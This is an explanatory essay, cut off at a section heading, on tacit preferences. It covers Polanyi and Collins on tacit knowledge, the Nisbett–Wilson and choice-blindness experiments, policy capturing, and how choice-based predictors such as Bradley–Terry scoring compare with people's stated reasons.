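# Tacit preferences: what people reveal by choosing but cannot say

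## What makes a preference tacit, and how to test for it

A tacit preference is a stable preference that shows in a person's choices but that the person's own words do not describe well enough to predict those choices. Suppose an editor shows a reader several hundred pairs of paragraphs over a few weeks, each pair being two versions of the same paragraph, and asks which version is better. The editor repeats some pairs without telling her, and she usually makes the same choice again. When asked why, the reader says that the ones she likes "flow". She means it, and it may well be true, but a stranger who knew only that could do little better than guess which version of a new paragraph she would choose.

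People judge faces, jokes, pictures and tunes with some consistency but without much explanation. There are two ways to learn a person's preferences in order to predict such judgements. Talking means learning them from the person's own words: a written description, answers to open questions, or a conversation. Choosing means learning them from the person's picks between examples, usually two at a time. A person's stated preference is what she says matters to her, and her revealed preference is what her choices or ratings show matters to her. The two can differ even when she is being honest.

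"Flow" is an attribute, a quality that a person perceives and can name. Average sentence length is a cue, a feature of the text that anyone can measure. The stranger is stuck because the reader has named an attribute without tying it to any cue.

### Three situations behind "I can't say"

A preference can seem tacit simply because nobody asked the right question. A reader who dislikes paragraphs that open with a long subordinate clause may not say so when asked "Why do you like this one?", because it never struck her as worth mentioning. If she can state the preference when asked about openings, it isn't tacit.

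Alternatively, the reader may lack words for her preference that someone else has. A linguist might notice from her picks that she favours paragraphs in which each sentence starts from something the previous sentence introduced and puts its new information at the end. The reader could not have produced that description and might not even recognise herself in it. But if it predicts her picks, the preference can be described and is tacit only to her.

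In the remaining situation, no one could write a manageable description of the preference. Her picks may depend on rhythm, vocabulary, subject and tone together, with each mattering more or less according to the others, so an account precise enough to predict her picks would be nearly as long as a list of them. A description with ten thousand conditions could be written in English, but no one could say it in an interview or apply it afterwards.

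When someone explains a preference only by saying "it flows", an interviewer can't tell from that answer why the explanation stops there. The person may not have been asked enough questions, may lack the words, or may have a preference that no description can capture. The first case calls for more questions, the second for a more articulate observer, and the third for examples.

### Knowing more than one can tell

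Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the idea that people know things they cannot put into words its modern form. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with skills. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance, yet she may have no idea how she does it, or a mistaken one. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness, in which people attend to a whole such as the ride, a face or the meaning of a sentence, from subsidiary awareness, in which they rely on its parts without attending to them. People can report what they attend to, but they are uncertain or ignorant about what they merely rely on.

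On this account, a larger vocabulary would not be enough to remove the difficulty, because a part contributes to the whole only while the person relies on it, and attending to it changes it. Polanyi's example is the word "table", which loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times while attending to the sound and the movement of the lips. If the same holds for a paragraph, asking a reader which features she responded to makes her read it differently from when she formed her preference. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice. Polanyi accepted that some parts can be identified, as when motion studies identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He also thought that taking a whole apart could deepen a person's understanding of it, provided that she then put it back together.

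A correct description can be useless to the person who receives it. *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (Polanyi, 1964) gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle. For a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by that angle. The rule is true, but it would not help a learner. A description of a taste might likewise be accurate but impossible for anyone to apply.

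Recognising a face is more like having a preference than riding a bicycle is. People can easily pick out an acquaintance, but their description will usually fit millions of others. Polanyi reported that the British police of his day let witnesses choose from a file of 550 slides of facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, instead of describing the face they remembered. The composite picture made from the closest matches served only as one clue among others. Polanyi also described how Claus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only in a film of him walking. Choosing works only as well as the examples allow, and the photographs could not show how Gold walked.

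Polanyi saw that a person's claim to know what she cannot tell stops being odd once two people are involved. He cited a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify them when asked. The experimenter had a record of what the subjects did, while the subjects had only their own reports. A test for tacit preferences needs the same division, with one party recording the choices, the other describing the preferences in words, and someone comparing the two.

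### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he sorts tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and complains that Polanyi tended to mystify it.

Collins describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or fails to mention something because they do not realise the other person needs to know it, which Collins calls mismatched saliences. Somatic tacit knowledge consists of bodily abilities, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that both kinds can in principle become explicit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to the life of a group, and he sees no way of making it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that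 some future genius might explain social life well enough to do it. His example of collective knowledge is a martial artist who could win a fight by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat. This would not be a right move, because only the group's practice settles what counts as right.

All three kinds usually occur together, and according to Collins they feel alike to the person who has them, which is probably why nobody had distinguished them before. The reader's preferences mix them too. Her unmentioned dislike of long openings is relational. Her sense of where a sentence stumbles may be partly somatic, if it comes from the rhythm of reading. What she hears as smooth surely owes something to what the people around her write and praise, which shifts over the years without anyone announcing it. These kinds match the three situations above only loosely, because Collins sorts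 knowledge by what makes it hard to make explicit, while the situations differ in who could supply the words. The linguist might supply them for a habit of any of Collins's kinds.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, shows why these questions should be kept separate. Collins had suggested that riding a bicycle is "not quite so tacit after all", since a fast enough robot might ride by Polanyi's formula. According to the critique, a machine's success should not change what a human rider knows or how she knows it. The same is true of taste. A linguist or a computer may be able to describe the reader's preference, but that does not change whether she can describe it herself, which is what the definition at the head of this section is about.

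The same critique raises a harder problem. Tacit knowledge has to be both tacit and knowledge, and accounts that show it is one tend not to show it is the other. In the early days of Collins's laser, scientists who copied working designs got the length of one wire (the top lead) right without knowing that it mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* doubts that this was knowledge, because the builders were copying a design and not responding to the length at all. Similarly, if the writers whom the reader admires happen to write short paragraphs, her picks will correlate with shortness even though she never responds to it.

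Taste also lacks a check that skill has. A cyclist who does not know how to ride falls off, but nothing comparable happens to a reader who is wrong about her own preferences. A test can only compare what she believes about her preferences with the other choices she makes.

### Noise, non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Someone who can't explain a preference may not have one. Before calling a preference tacit, an investigator has to rule out this and other cases that look similar from outside.

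Noise is random variation in the answers, from causes such as a slip of the finger, a moment's inattention, or a pair so close that either answer would do. It usually occurs alongside a real preference. A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no preference but answers because a response seemed to be required. A constructed preference is formed while answering, so it depends on how the question is put. A reader with no settled view of two paragraphs might favour one when asked "Which would you rather read?" and the other when asked "Which is better written?"

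*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train language models, ranks such answers by how much information they carry about what the person values. Non-attitudes carry none, constructed preferences carry some, and genuine preferences carry the most. The paper treats measurement errors, such as answers from someone who misread the task, as a separate category. In its account, a genuine preference tends to hold steady over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person chooses, and fit with their related attitudes. Each of these traits suggests a test, and the tests give different results for different kinds of answers.

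| | Same pair shown again | Same pair, question reworded | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit preference | Same pick on most repeats | Same pick on most repeats | Past picks predict well, the person's words do not |
| Constructed preference | Often the same pick | Pick shifts with the wording | Past picks predict while the wording stays fixed |
| Non-attitude | Close to a coin toss, unless a habit fills in | No steady pattern | Nothing predicts, apart from the habit |
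| Noise on top of a preference | Occasional reversals | Occasional reversals | Limits how well any predictor can do |

Consistent answers to a repeated question are only weak evidence of a tacit preference. The same wording can lead someone to construct the same preference each time. Someone with a non-attitude can also answer consistently by falling back on a habit, such as always taking the paragraph on the left. Swapping the paragraphs exposes that habit, but detecting a constructed preference requires changing the wording or setting. There is no sharp line between a constructed preference and a weak one. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a preference that one can measure and reasonably use.

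Consistency checks also cannot detect when people mean different things by the same word. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each of them can apply their own meaning with complete consistency. The reader and the editor may likewise mean different things by "flow", and then the interview fails without either of them noticing, because both believe they have understood each other.

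### From picks to scores

Choosing yields a pile of separate verdicts: this paragraph over that one, that one over a third. To predict new choices from them, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. The model gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. For items i and j with scores s_i and s_j,

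P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

When the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. When i scores 1 higher than j, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the person picks i about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score does not change the probabilities. The fitted scores are the set that makes the recorded picks most probable.

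The model can predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose that, based on the reader's picks, it scores paragraph A 1 point above B, and B half a point above C. It then predicts that she would choose B over C about 62% of the time and A over C, which are 1.5 points apart, about 82% of the time, even if she never compared A with C.

It also shows how a real preference can look like wavering. At a difference of 1, the reader picks A 73% of the time. If she answers twice, independently, her answers agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. An investigator who saw only that 61% might suspect she was choosing at random, although she picks A almost three times as often as B.

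Giving each item a single score is still a strong assumption. If what someone values in a paragraph changes with the one beside it, she may reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Scores for particular paragraphs also can't predict how she would judge one she hasn't seen. That requires computing the score from the text, as a reward model does after being trained on human judgements to score new outputs as those people would. In a common training method, the model scores two texts, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference into the probability that a person would pick one over the other, and the model is adjusted until the recorded picks come out as probable.

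### The test in four parts

An investigator can call a preference tacit with some confidence when four conditions hold: the person chooses the same way when asked again; a predictor trained on the person's choices does well on held-out labels; a predictor given the person's words does worse on the same labels; and the gap is not due to the second predictor misinterpreting those words. A held-out label is a judgement by the person that is used only to test the predictors.

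To check whether a person repeats her choices, the investigator shows her some pairs a second time, with the positions swapped and after a gap long enough for her to have forgotten her first answers. Her repeat agreement is the proportion of these pairs on which she gives the same answer both times. It limits how accurate any predictor can be, since no method can reliably predict an answer that she would not reliably repeat.

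A flexible enough predictor can fit any list of past picks, even picks made by tossing a coin, so a good fit is no evidence of a preference. The predictor has to be tested on held-out labels, and the paragraphs in the test should be new. If paragraph A appears in twenty pairs and the predictor has learned from nineteen of them that the reader likes A, it can get the twentieth right without having learned anything about flow. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice with a large body of recorded human verdicts. It splits the verdicts by context, for instance by the question that a set of answers responds to, and does not use the test portion until the final scoring. With pairs, the natural measure is the percentage of held-out picks that a predictor gets right. Where people have accepted or rejected items one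 by one, studies often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a preferred item above a non-preferred one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Success on held-out labels does not show which features the predictor used. Some features predict a verdict but have nothing to do with quality, such as the time of day someone posted a text. Spangher and colleagues searched their data for such features and corrected for the ones they found. An investigator working with a single reader would want to do the same for length, position on the screen and subject matter, or at least measure how much of the score depends on them.

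The comparison with words also needs a predictor. This is the listener, a person or program that uses what the subject said to predict which option she will choose in each held-out pair. If the listener's predictions are worse than those made from choices, the words may not have contained the preference, or the listener may have failed to extract it. The interview can also be at fault. *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation*, an experimental paper on learning without awareness, notes that a person may know something explicitly, and have it ready to mind, while the form of the test keeps her from conveying it. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* finds that forced-choice tasks are better at bringing out implicit knowledge than free reports and questionnaires. This is a good reason to use choices, but it also means that when talking falls short, the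 cause may be that open questions are a less sensitive test, rather than anything about the preference.

To check the listener, one can have a different interviewer ask narrower questions or a different listener read the same transcript. One can also test the listener on an easy case, in which someone chooses by a simple rule, such as always taking the paragraph with the shorter sentences, and then states the rule in an interview. A listener that cannot predict those choices can't be relied on for harder ones. Spangher and colleagues ran similar checks on what they call the articulability gap, which is how much better a model trained directly on judgements predicts them than a model limited to criteria written in words. They looked for criteria they might have missed, improved the wording, and tried stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria. They still don't call the remaining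 gap tacit knowledge, because they say they have only ruled out rival explanations. They add that what counts as articulable depends on the judge, since a judge who knows more can do more with the same phrase.

In a related method, studies of self-insight often fit a statistical model to a person's judgements, ask her how she judges, and treat every mismatch as her mistake. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, asks why the fitted model should count as the correct one. Held-out labels partly answer this, because both predictors are tested on the same unseen choices and neither is assumed to be correct. But those labels are choices made in the same format as the ones that trained the choice predictor, so the test measures only which predictor better foresees more choices of that kind. If the aim is to predict which paragraph the reader will be glad to have read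 a month later, her words might do better than this comparison suggests.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reader chooses between paragraphs in 600 pairs. A predictor learns from her choices on 400 pairs, and the other 200, which share no paragraphs with those 400, are held out for testing. Two weeks later she judges 100 of the pairs again with left and right swapped, and picks the same paragraph in 85. She also gives a 40-minute interview, and a listener predicts her 200 held-out choices from the transcript alone.

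Repeat agreement of 85% might seem to mean that no predictor can be right more than 85% of the time. The limit is usually higher, because a disagreement between two answers can come from an error in either one, whereas a predictor has to match only one of them. Suppose that on every pair she has a usual pick, and that each answer departs from it with the same probability e, independently of the other answer. Her two answers agree if both are usual or both are departures:

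(1 − e)² + e² = 0.85

The solution is e ≈ 0.08. A predictor that always gave her usual pick for each pair would match a single recorded answer about 92% of the time, which is the maximum expected accuracy.

The 92% ceiling on prediction accuracy assumes that her answers are independent and that her errors are spread evenly across pairs. If she remembers her earlier answers, her agreement rises even though her judgement is no steadier, and 92% is too high. If her errors are uneven, the ceiling is also lower. In the extreme case, she is perfectly steady on 70% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Her agreement is still 85% (all of the 70, half of the 30), but the best possible predictor is right only 85% of the time. As long as her answers are independent, the ceiling lies between 85% and 92%.

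The predictor trained on choices gets 78% of the held-out picks right. The predictor working from the interview gets 65%.

The choice predictor's 78% accuracy on paragraphs she had not yet judged shows that her picks follow some pattern, since noise would not carry over to new paragraphs. Her interview answers also helped predict her picks. Guessing would give 50%, so the predictor based on her words scored 15 points above chance, a little over half of the choice predictor's 28. The 13-point gap between the two reflects regularity in her choices that did not come across in this interview with this listener.

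Chance could account for part of the difference. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the difference with 200 test pairs is roughly ±9 points, so a 13-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With 50 pairs, the margin would be about ±18 points, and the same result would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

The choice predictor learned from 400 judgements and the listener from 40 minutes of talk, and nobody knows how many judgements would make the comparison fair. With 30 judgements, the choice predictor might have done worse than the interview. The pattern in her picks may rest on a preference she constructed in response to this particular question, in which case a new wording could undo it, or it may rest on length. Neither method closed the 14-point gap between 78% and the ceiling, though more picks or more talk might close some of it.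 If the listener was right on 30 of the 44 pairs, out of 200, that the choice predictor got wrong, her interview would contain information that her 400 choices had not yet revealed.

The 13 points also don't show which kind of "cannot say" is at work. Testing that takes further trials on fresh pairs. If a second interview, with direct questions about openings and rhythm, brings the listener close to the choice predictor, nobody had asked the right question. If the linguist's description does so after the reader's own attempts have failed, the reader lacked the words. If neither helps, the preference may be the kind that no manageable description can capture, but this can't be confirmed, because another interviewer or linguist may still find the words.

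## Laboratory tests of whether people know what drives their choices

In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, ran a series of small experiments on whether people can tell what has influenced their judgements. In each, they changed a detail of a situation, measured whether the change affected people's responses, and then asked them whether it had. The answers were hardly ever right. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that people usually denied the influence of details that had affected them and credited details that had made no difference.

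### Plausible reasons and actual causes

In the best-known of these experiments, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence such choices through the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers like to look at everything before deciding, and so favour what they see last.

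The stocking experiment is weak evidence about tacit preferences because the pairs were identical, so there was nothing to prefer. A tendency to choose the one on the right is the kind of habit that decides a choice when people have no real attitude toward the options. The experiment also shows an effect of position only for the group as a whole. About a quarter of people would pick the right-most of four pairs even if position had no effect, so some of those who denied its influence were correct, and nobody can tell which ones.

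*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should be able to report. A shopper may be right that one pair seemed sheerer to her than the rest without knowing that it seemed so because of its position on the table.

In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman, washing her baby, accidentally lets the child drown. Some read the whole scene, while others read a version missing a passage about the baby's messy crib, a passage describing the baby, or both. Cutting a passage changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said that it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passages only afterwards predicted much the same effect.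 Opposite effects on different readers could cancel out in the average, but most students claimed an effect in the same direction, which the average did not show.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgement, not by looking back at how they made it. They draw the answer from rules and theories they share with those around them. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have worked out why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked only that his enemies weren't there. Such an answer will often be true. Polanyi had held that people have knowledge they can't put into words, and Nisbett and Wilson added that people's explanations sometimes go beyond what they can know.

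If people consult shared theories to say what influenced their judgments, outsiders should be able to identify those influences equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with an application for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Women read a file, rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who saw no file, estimated how much such details would influence their own ratings.

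For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects of the five details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. The two groups' answers agreed closely for all four ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories, which happen to be correct for intelligence. They proposed counting a correct report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

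This standard has held up better than the experiment behind it. Each of those correlations rests on five details, and with five points, a correlation stronger than 0.88 in either direction occurs by chance about one time in twenty. The correlations also compare average reports with average effects. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody could check her report against the detail's effect on her.

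Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about which details would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. They conceded that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right to name a different cause as more important. They also accepted that people have private knowledge of their sensations, evaluations and plans. On this view, a reader comparing versions of a paragraph can know which one she prefers, but her explanation of why is a theory that a stranger might have offered.

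### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to catch individual people giving a false reason for a choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and handed over the face the participant had turned down.

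Participants noticed the switch immediately on 46 of 354 switched trials (13%). Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of switches. Total detection across all groups was no more than 26%, including people who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something. Unlimited time improved detection, but the similarity of the faces made no difference. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

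The explanations are the more important part of the result for anyone who relies on interviews. Three raters, who did not know which trials involved a switch, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those for real choices and those for switched ones. Some explanations of switched choices fit only the face the person had rejected, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Many were general enough to fit either.

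Johansson told the Digest of the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. The effect also occurs without photographs. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tried their choice again and explained it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* summarises later experiments in which many participants still missed the change after researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social pressure.

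Choice blindness experiments show that a fluent, confident and detailed reason can be false, and that an interviewer can't tell by listening. They don't show how often the reasons people give for their real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, that people normally invent their reasons, but they couldn't check the explanations people gave on ordinary trials. Explanations from manipulated and ordinary trials sound alike, but most of the ordinary ones could still be true.

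The trick also cannot reveal whether the participants had stable preferences, because nobody judged the unswitched pairs again. Someone who found both faces about equally attractive had little preference to defend. A reason that is false of one choice can still describe the person's general taste. The participant who praised dark hair may well favour it in most pairs, and researchers could test this by checking her statement against pairs she had not yet judged. Testing whether explaining a choice alters it takes a different experiment, because these participants gave their reasons after choosing.

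### Recovering a person's weights from her judgements

To check a person's account of her own taste, an investigator needs an independent measure of what drives her judgements. The usual measure goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared perception to a lens in the mid-twentieth century. A perceiver can't directly observe how far away an object is or how honest a stranger is, so she combines several imperfect cues into a single judgement, as a lens brings rays of light together. Brunswik's lens model describes both how well each cue indicates the truth and how heavily the perceiver relies on it. In matters of taste there is no truth to indicate, so investigators measure only how heavily she relies on each cue. This is known as policy capturing, and a person's policy is the set of weights she gives to the cues.

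Suppose an investigator wants to capture the policy of the reader who likes paragraphs that flow. The numbers here are invented.

1. He prepares 120 paragraphs that vary in average sentence length, in the number of abstract nouns and in total length. He mixes the cues so that, for example, paragraphs with long sentences contain no more abstract nouns than the others.
2. The reader scores each paragraph from 0 to 100.
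3. He runs a regression, which finds the weights that come closest to reproducing her scores. If S, A and L measure how many standard deviations a paragraph is above average in sentence length, abstract nouns and total length, the result might be: score = 50 − 12S − 5A − 3L. Sentence length then has 60% of the total weight, abstract nouns 25% and total length 15%.
4. He asks her to divide 100 points among the three cues according to how much each mattered. She gives 30 to sentence length, 40 to abstract nouns and 30 to total length.

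Her self-insight is poor by the usual measure, with a correlation of about −0.3 between her stated weights and the fitted ones. Yet the two sets of weights would rank most paragraphs similarly, because both penalise the same three things. If the cues are independent and follow a bell curve, scores computed from her stated weights correlate about 0.84 with scores computed from the fitted weights, and the same paragraph would get the higher score in roughly four pairs out of five. A person can therefore misjudge her weights badly and still give an interviewer most of what he needs to predict her choices, largely by telling him which features she dislikes, such as long sentences.

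Other problems come from the cues. In paragraphs taken from real books, long sentences and abstract nouns tend to occur together, so a regression can't separate a reader's dislike of one from her dislike of the other. A cue's fitted weight also depends on how much that cue varies in the sample. For example, a tenant might say that rent matters most to her in a study where all the flats cost between £900 and £920 a month but are one to eleven kilometres from her work. Distance will dominate her fitted weights, and her statement will count as a mistake, though rent might well decide her choice in a real search.

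In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies comparing the weights judges said they gave to different pieces of information with the weights fitted to their actual judgments. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality-test scores, or stockbrokers assessing shares from figures such as growth potential and earnings ratio. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor, because every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost every study in the same literature had also found at least some agreement. They attributed this agreement to training, since a clinician learns which test scores should count and could recite the weights before seeing a patient. They recommended asking judges what weights a colleague or an ideal judge would use, to find out whether judges'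 reports about themselves add anything.

Rakow's objection that the fitted model may itself be wrong applies with some force to this older work. Many of the studies assumed that everyone weighs all the cues and adds them up. A judge who correctly said that one cue decided the matter could appear to lack insight because the regression assumed a judge who combined them all. Researchers still use the method widely, including on people's ratings of AI responses, and the assumption needs checking each time.

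People may also struggle to put their weights into numbers. In two papers published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty asked judges to pick out their own policy from a set belonging to different people. The judges recognised their own weights better than their attempts to state them would suggest. Some of the apparent lack of insight may therefore come from having to divide up 100 points, which few people do outside psychology studies. Such judges' preferences are tacit in the sense that they can recognise their weights but not state them accurately.

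Recognising one's own policy is itself a demanding test. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a study in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from those of their peers. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated themselves than those the researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognise her statistically derived policy might therefore also fail to recognise the one she stated, so her failure can't simply be attributed to a gap between what she says and what she does.

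### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people do know how much weight they give each attribute of an option. It reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, each participant made 100 choices between two options, using a table that described both by nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as the quality of the plot, dialogue and cinematography, and each participant had to watch the trailer of one of their chosen films at the end. After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale. They also ticked the attributes they had cared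 about, marked the most important one, and said in which direction each attribute had counted.

Besides the standard method of adding up weighted attributes, the researchers allowed for three shortcuts: choosing on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute one considers, and noting only which option is better on an attribute, not how much better. Together these make six possible ways of choosing. For each participant, the researchers worked out which ways best fitted the 100 choices, and what weights went with them. They also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and recovered those weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the participants chose in the standard way, which supports the suspicion that older studies had fitted the wrong model to many people.

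For each participant, the researchers then computed the correlation between the reported and fitted weights across the nine attributes. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
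| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three weightiest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named their whole method correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Participants who chose on a single attribute raised the average correlations, since they needed only to name that attribute to score a perfect 1. They made up about half of the participants in the home studies and 15% in the film study, but leaving them out lowers the correlations by only about 0.05. Most of the remaining participants ignored some of the nine attributes, and knowing which ones they ignored also raises the correlation. The result for the three most heavily weighted attributes shows that participants could also distinguish among the attributes they did care about, at least for homes. Their knowledge of how they had combined the attributes was much patchier.

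To apply the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed, Morris and colleagues recruited outside observers. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, copied them by pressing the same buttons, and answered the same questions about that person. The participants did better than the observers, even though only the observers earned more money for being more accurate. The participants' mean correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. This comparison is harder than in the job-application experiment, where the outsiders had seen nobody's judgements, and it tests each person's report against that person's own choices.

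Observers could thus infer a good deal from the choices alone, and participants may have done some of the same. Participants' additional accuracy must come from something the observers lacked. That might be introspection, memories of earlier house-hunting, or beliefs about themselves, such as "I'd hate a small home". Morris and colleagues think such memories and beliefs are unlikely to explain the whole advantage, though they don't claim to have ruled them out. People with more experience of renting or watching films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who resembled their participant in age, gender and so on. Either way, an interviewer can learn something from the person that an attentive stranger did not infer from her choices.

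Experts underestimated this result. When the researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists, their mean prediction for the average correlation was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80 and nobody went higher, while senior faculty were furthest off at 0.32. The experts were almost exactly right about the share of participants who would name their whole method correctly, which they predicted would be 36%. They had evidently adopted the earlier literature's pessimism about weights in particular.

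Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from near-perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. An interviewer therefore can't tell whose account to trust by asking people how well they know themselves, and would have to test each account against the person's choices.

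### Why films were harder

People may have less insight into their taste in films than into their wishes about kitchens and traffic, but the gap could also come from other differences between the two kinds of study. It remains about as wide without the single-attribute choosers, so their number doesn't explain it. The difference in materials may explain it. The researchers invented the homes and made sure that the two in each pair differed substantially on every attribute. The films were real, and their attribute values came from a database of users' ratings. If films with admired plots also tend to have admired dialogue, choices between them carry less information about whether a person cares about plot or dialogue, and the fitted weights become less certain. Even a perfectly accurate report would then correlate less well with those weights.

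Noise in the fitted weights could by itself explain the fall from 0.80 to 0.57 only if the weights were about half as reliable for films as for homes. One could check this by fitting the weights separately to two halves of a person's choices and seeing how well they match.

The observers' correlation fell even further than the participants' did, from about 0.63 for homes to 0.32 for films, although observers had no introspective access to the choices in either case. Something other than introspection therefore probably made films harder. The cause may have been the uncertain weights, or common sense may be a poorer guide to a stranger's taste in films than to what he wants in a home. The film participants were also better at naming their overall method, which doesn't fit the idea that every aspect of film choices is more hidden. An experiment with invented films, varied as freely as the homes,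 would help to separate the effect of the subject matter from that of the statistics.

### What the attribute table gives away

In all of these choices, the table listed the nine attributes with a value for each. It left out everything else that might sway a person in front of a real house, such as the light in the hallway or the smell. The questionnaire then listed the same nine attributes. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. The studies therefore measure whether people know how much weight they gave to attributes that someone else had picked out for them. The reader of paragraphs first has to notice that openings or sentence length matter to her at all.

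This largely reconciles the high correlations with the stocking study. Anyone would accept size and traffic as reasons for choosing a home, and participants could see information about both while they decided. But the position of a pair of stockings on a table is no reason to think it better made, and people denied that position had influenced them even when the interviewer suggested it. So people won't always recognise an influence when it is named. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of attributes that aren't presented explicitly. They propose an experiment combining the two traditions, which would use subtle visual cues of a kind known to shift such choices and test whether people can report the shift.

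The study's data already include material for a test closer to an interview. Before they saw any rating scale, all the participants described in their own words how they had made their choices, but the paper does not analyse these descriptions. A listener could try to use each person's description to predict their choices on held-out pairs. However, the descriptions probably borrow the nine attribute names from the table, so testing whether people can discover the attributes for themselves would require showing them options without labels, such as photographs of the rooms.

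## Experiments in which people explain a preference before choosing

People in the choice-blindness experiments explained their choices after making them, so those experiments could not show whether explaining a preference changes it. Timothy Wilson, who had run the stocking study with Nisbett, studied that question with the psychologist Jonathan Schooler. In *Thinking too much* (1991), they asked some students to analyse their reasons and then looked at what they preferred. If analysing reasons changes what people choose, an interviewer who starts by asking "why?" may record a taste that the person did not have before the question.

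### Jams and courses

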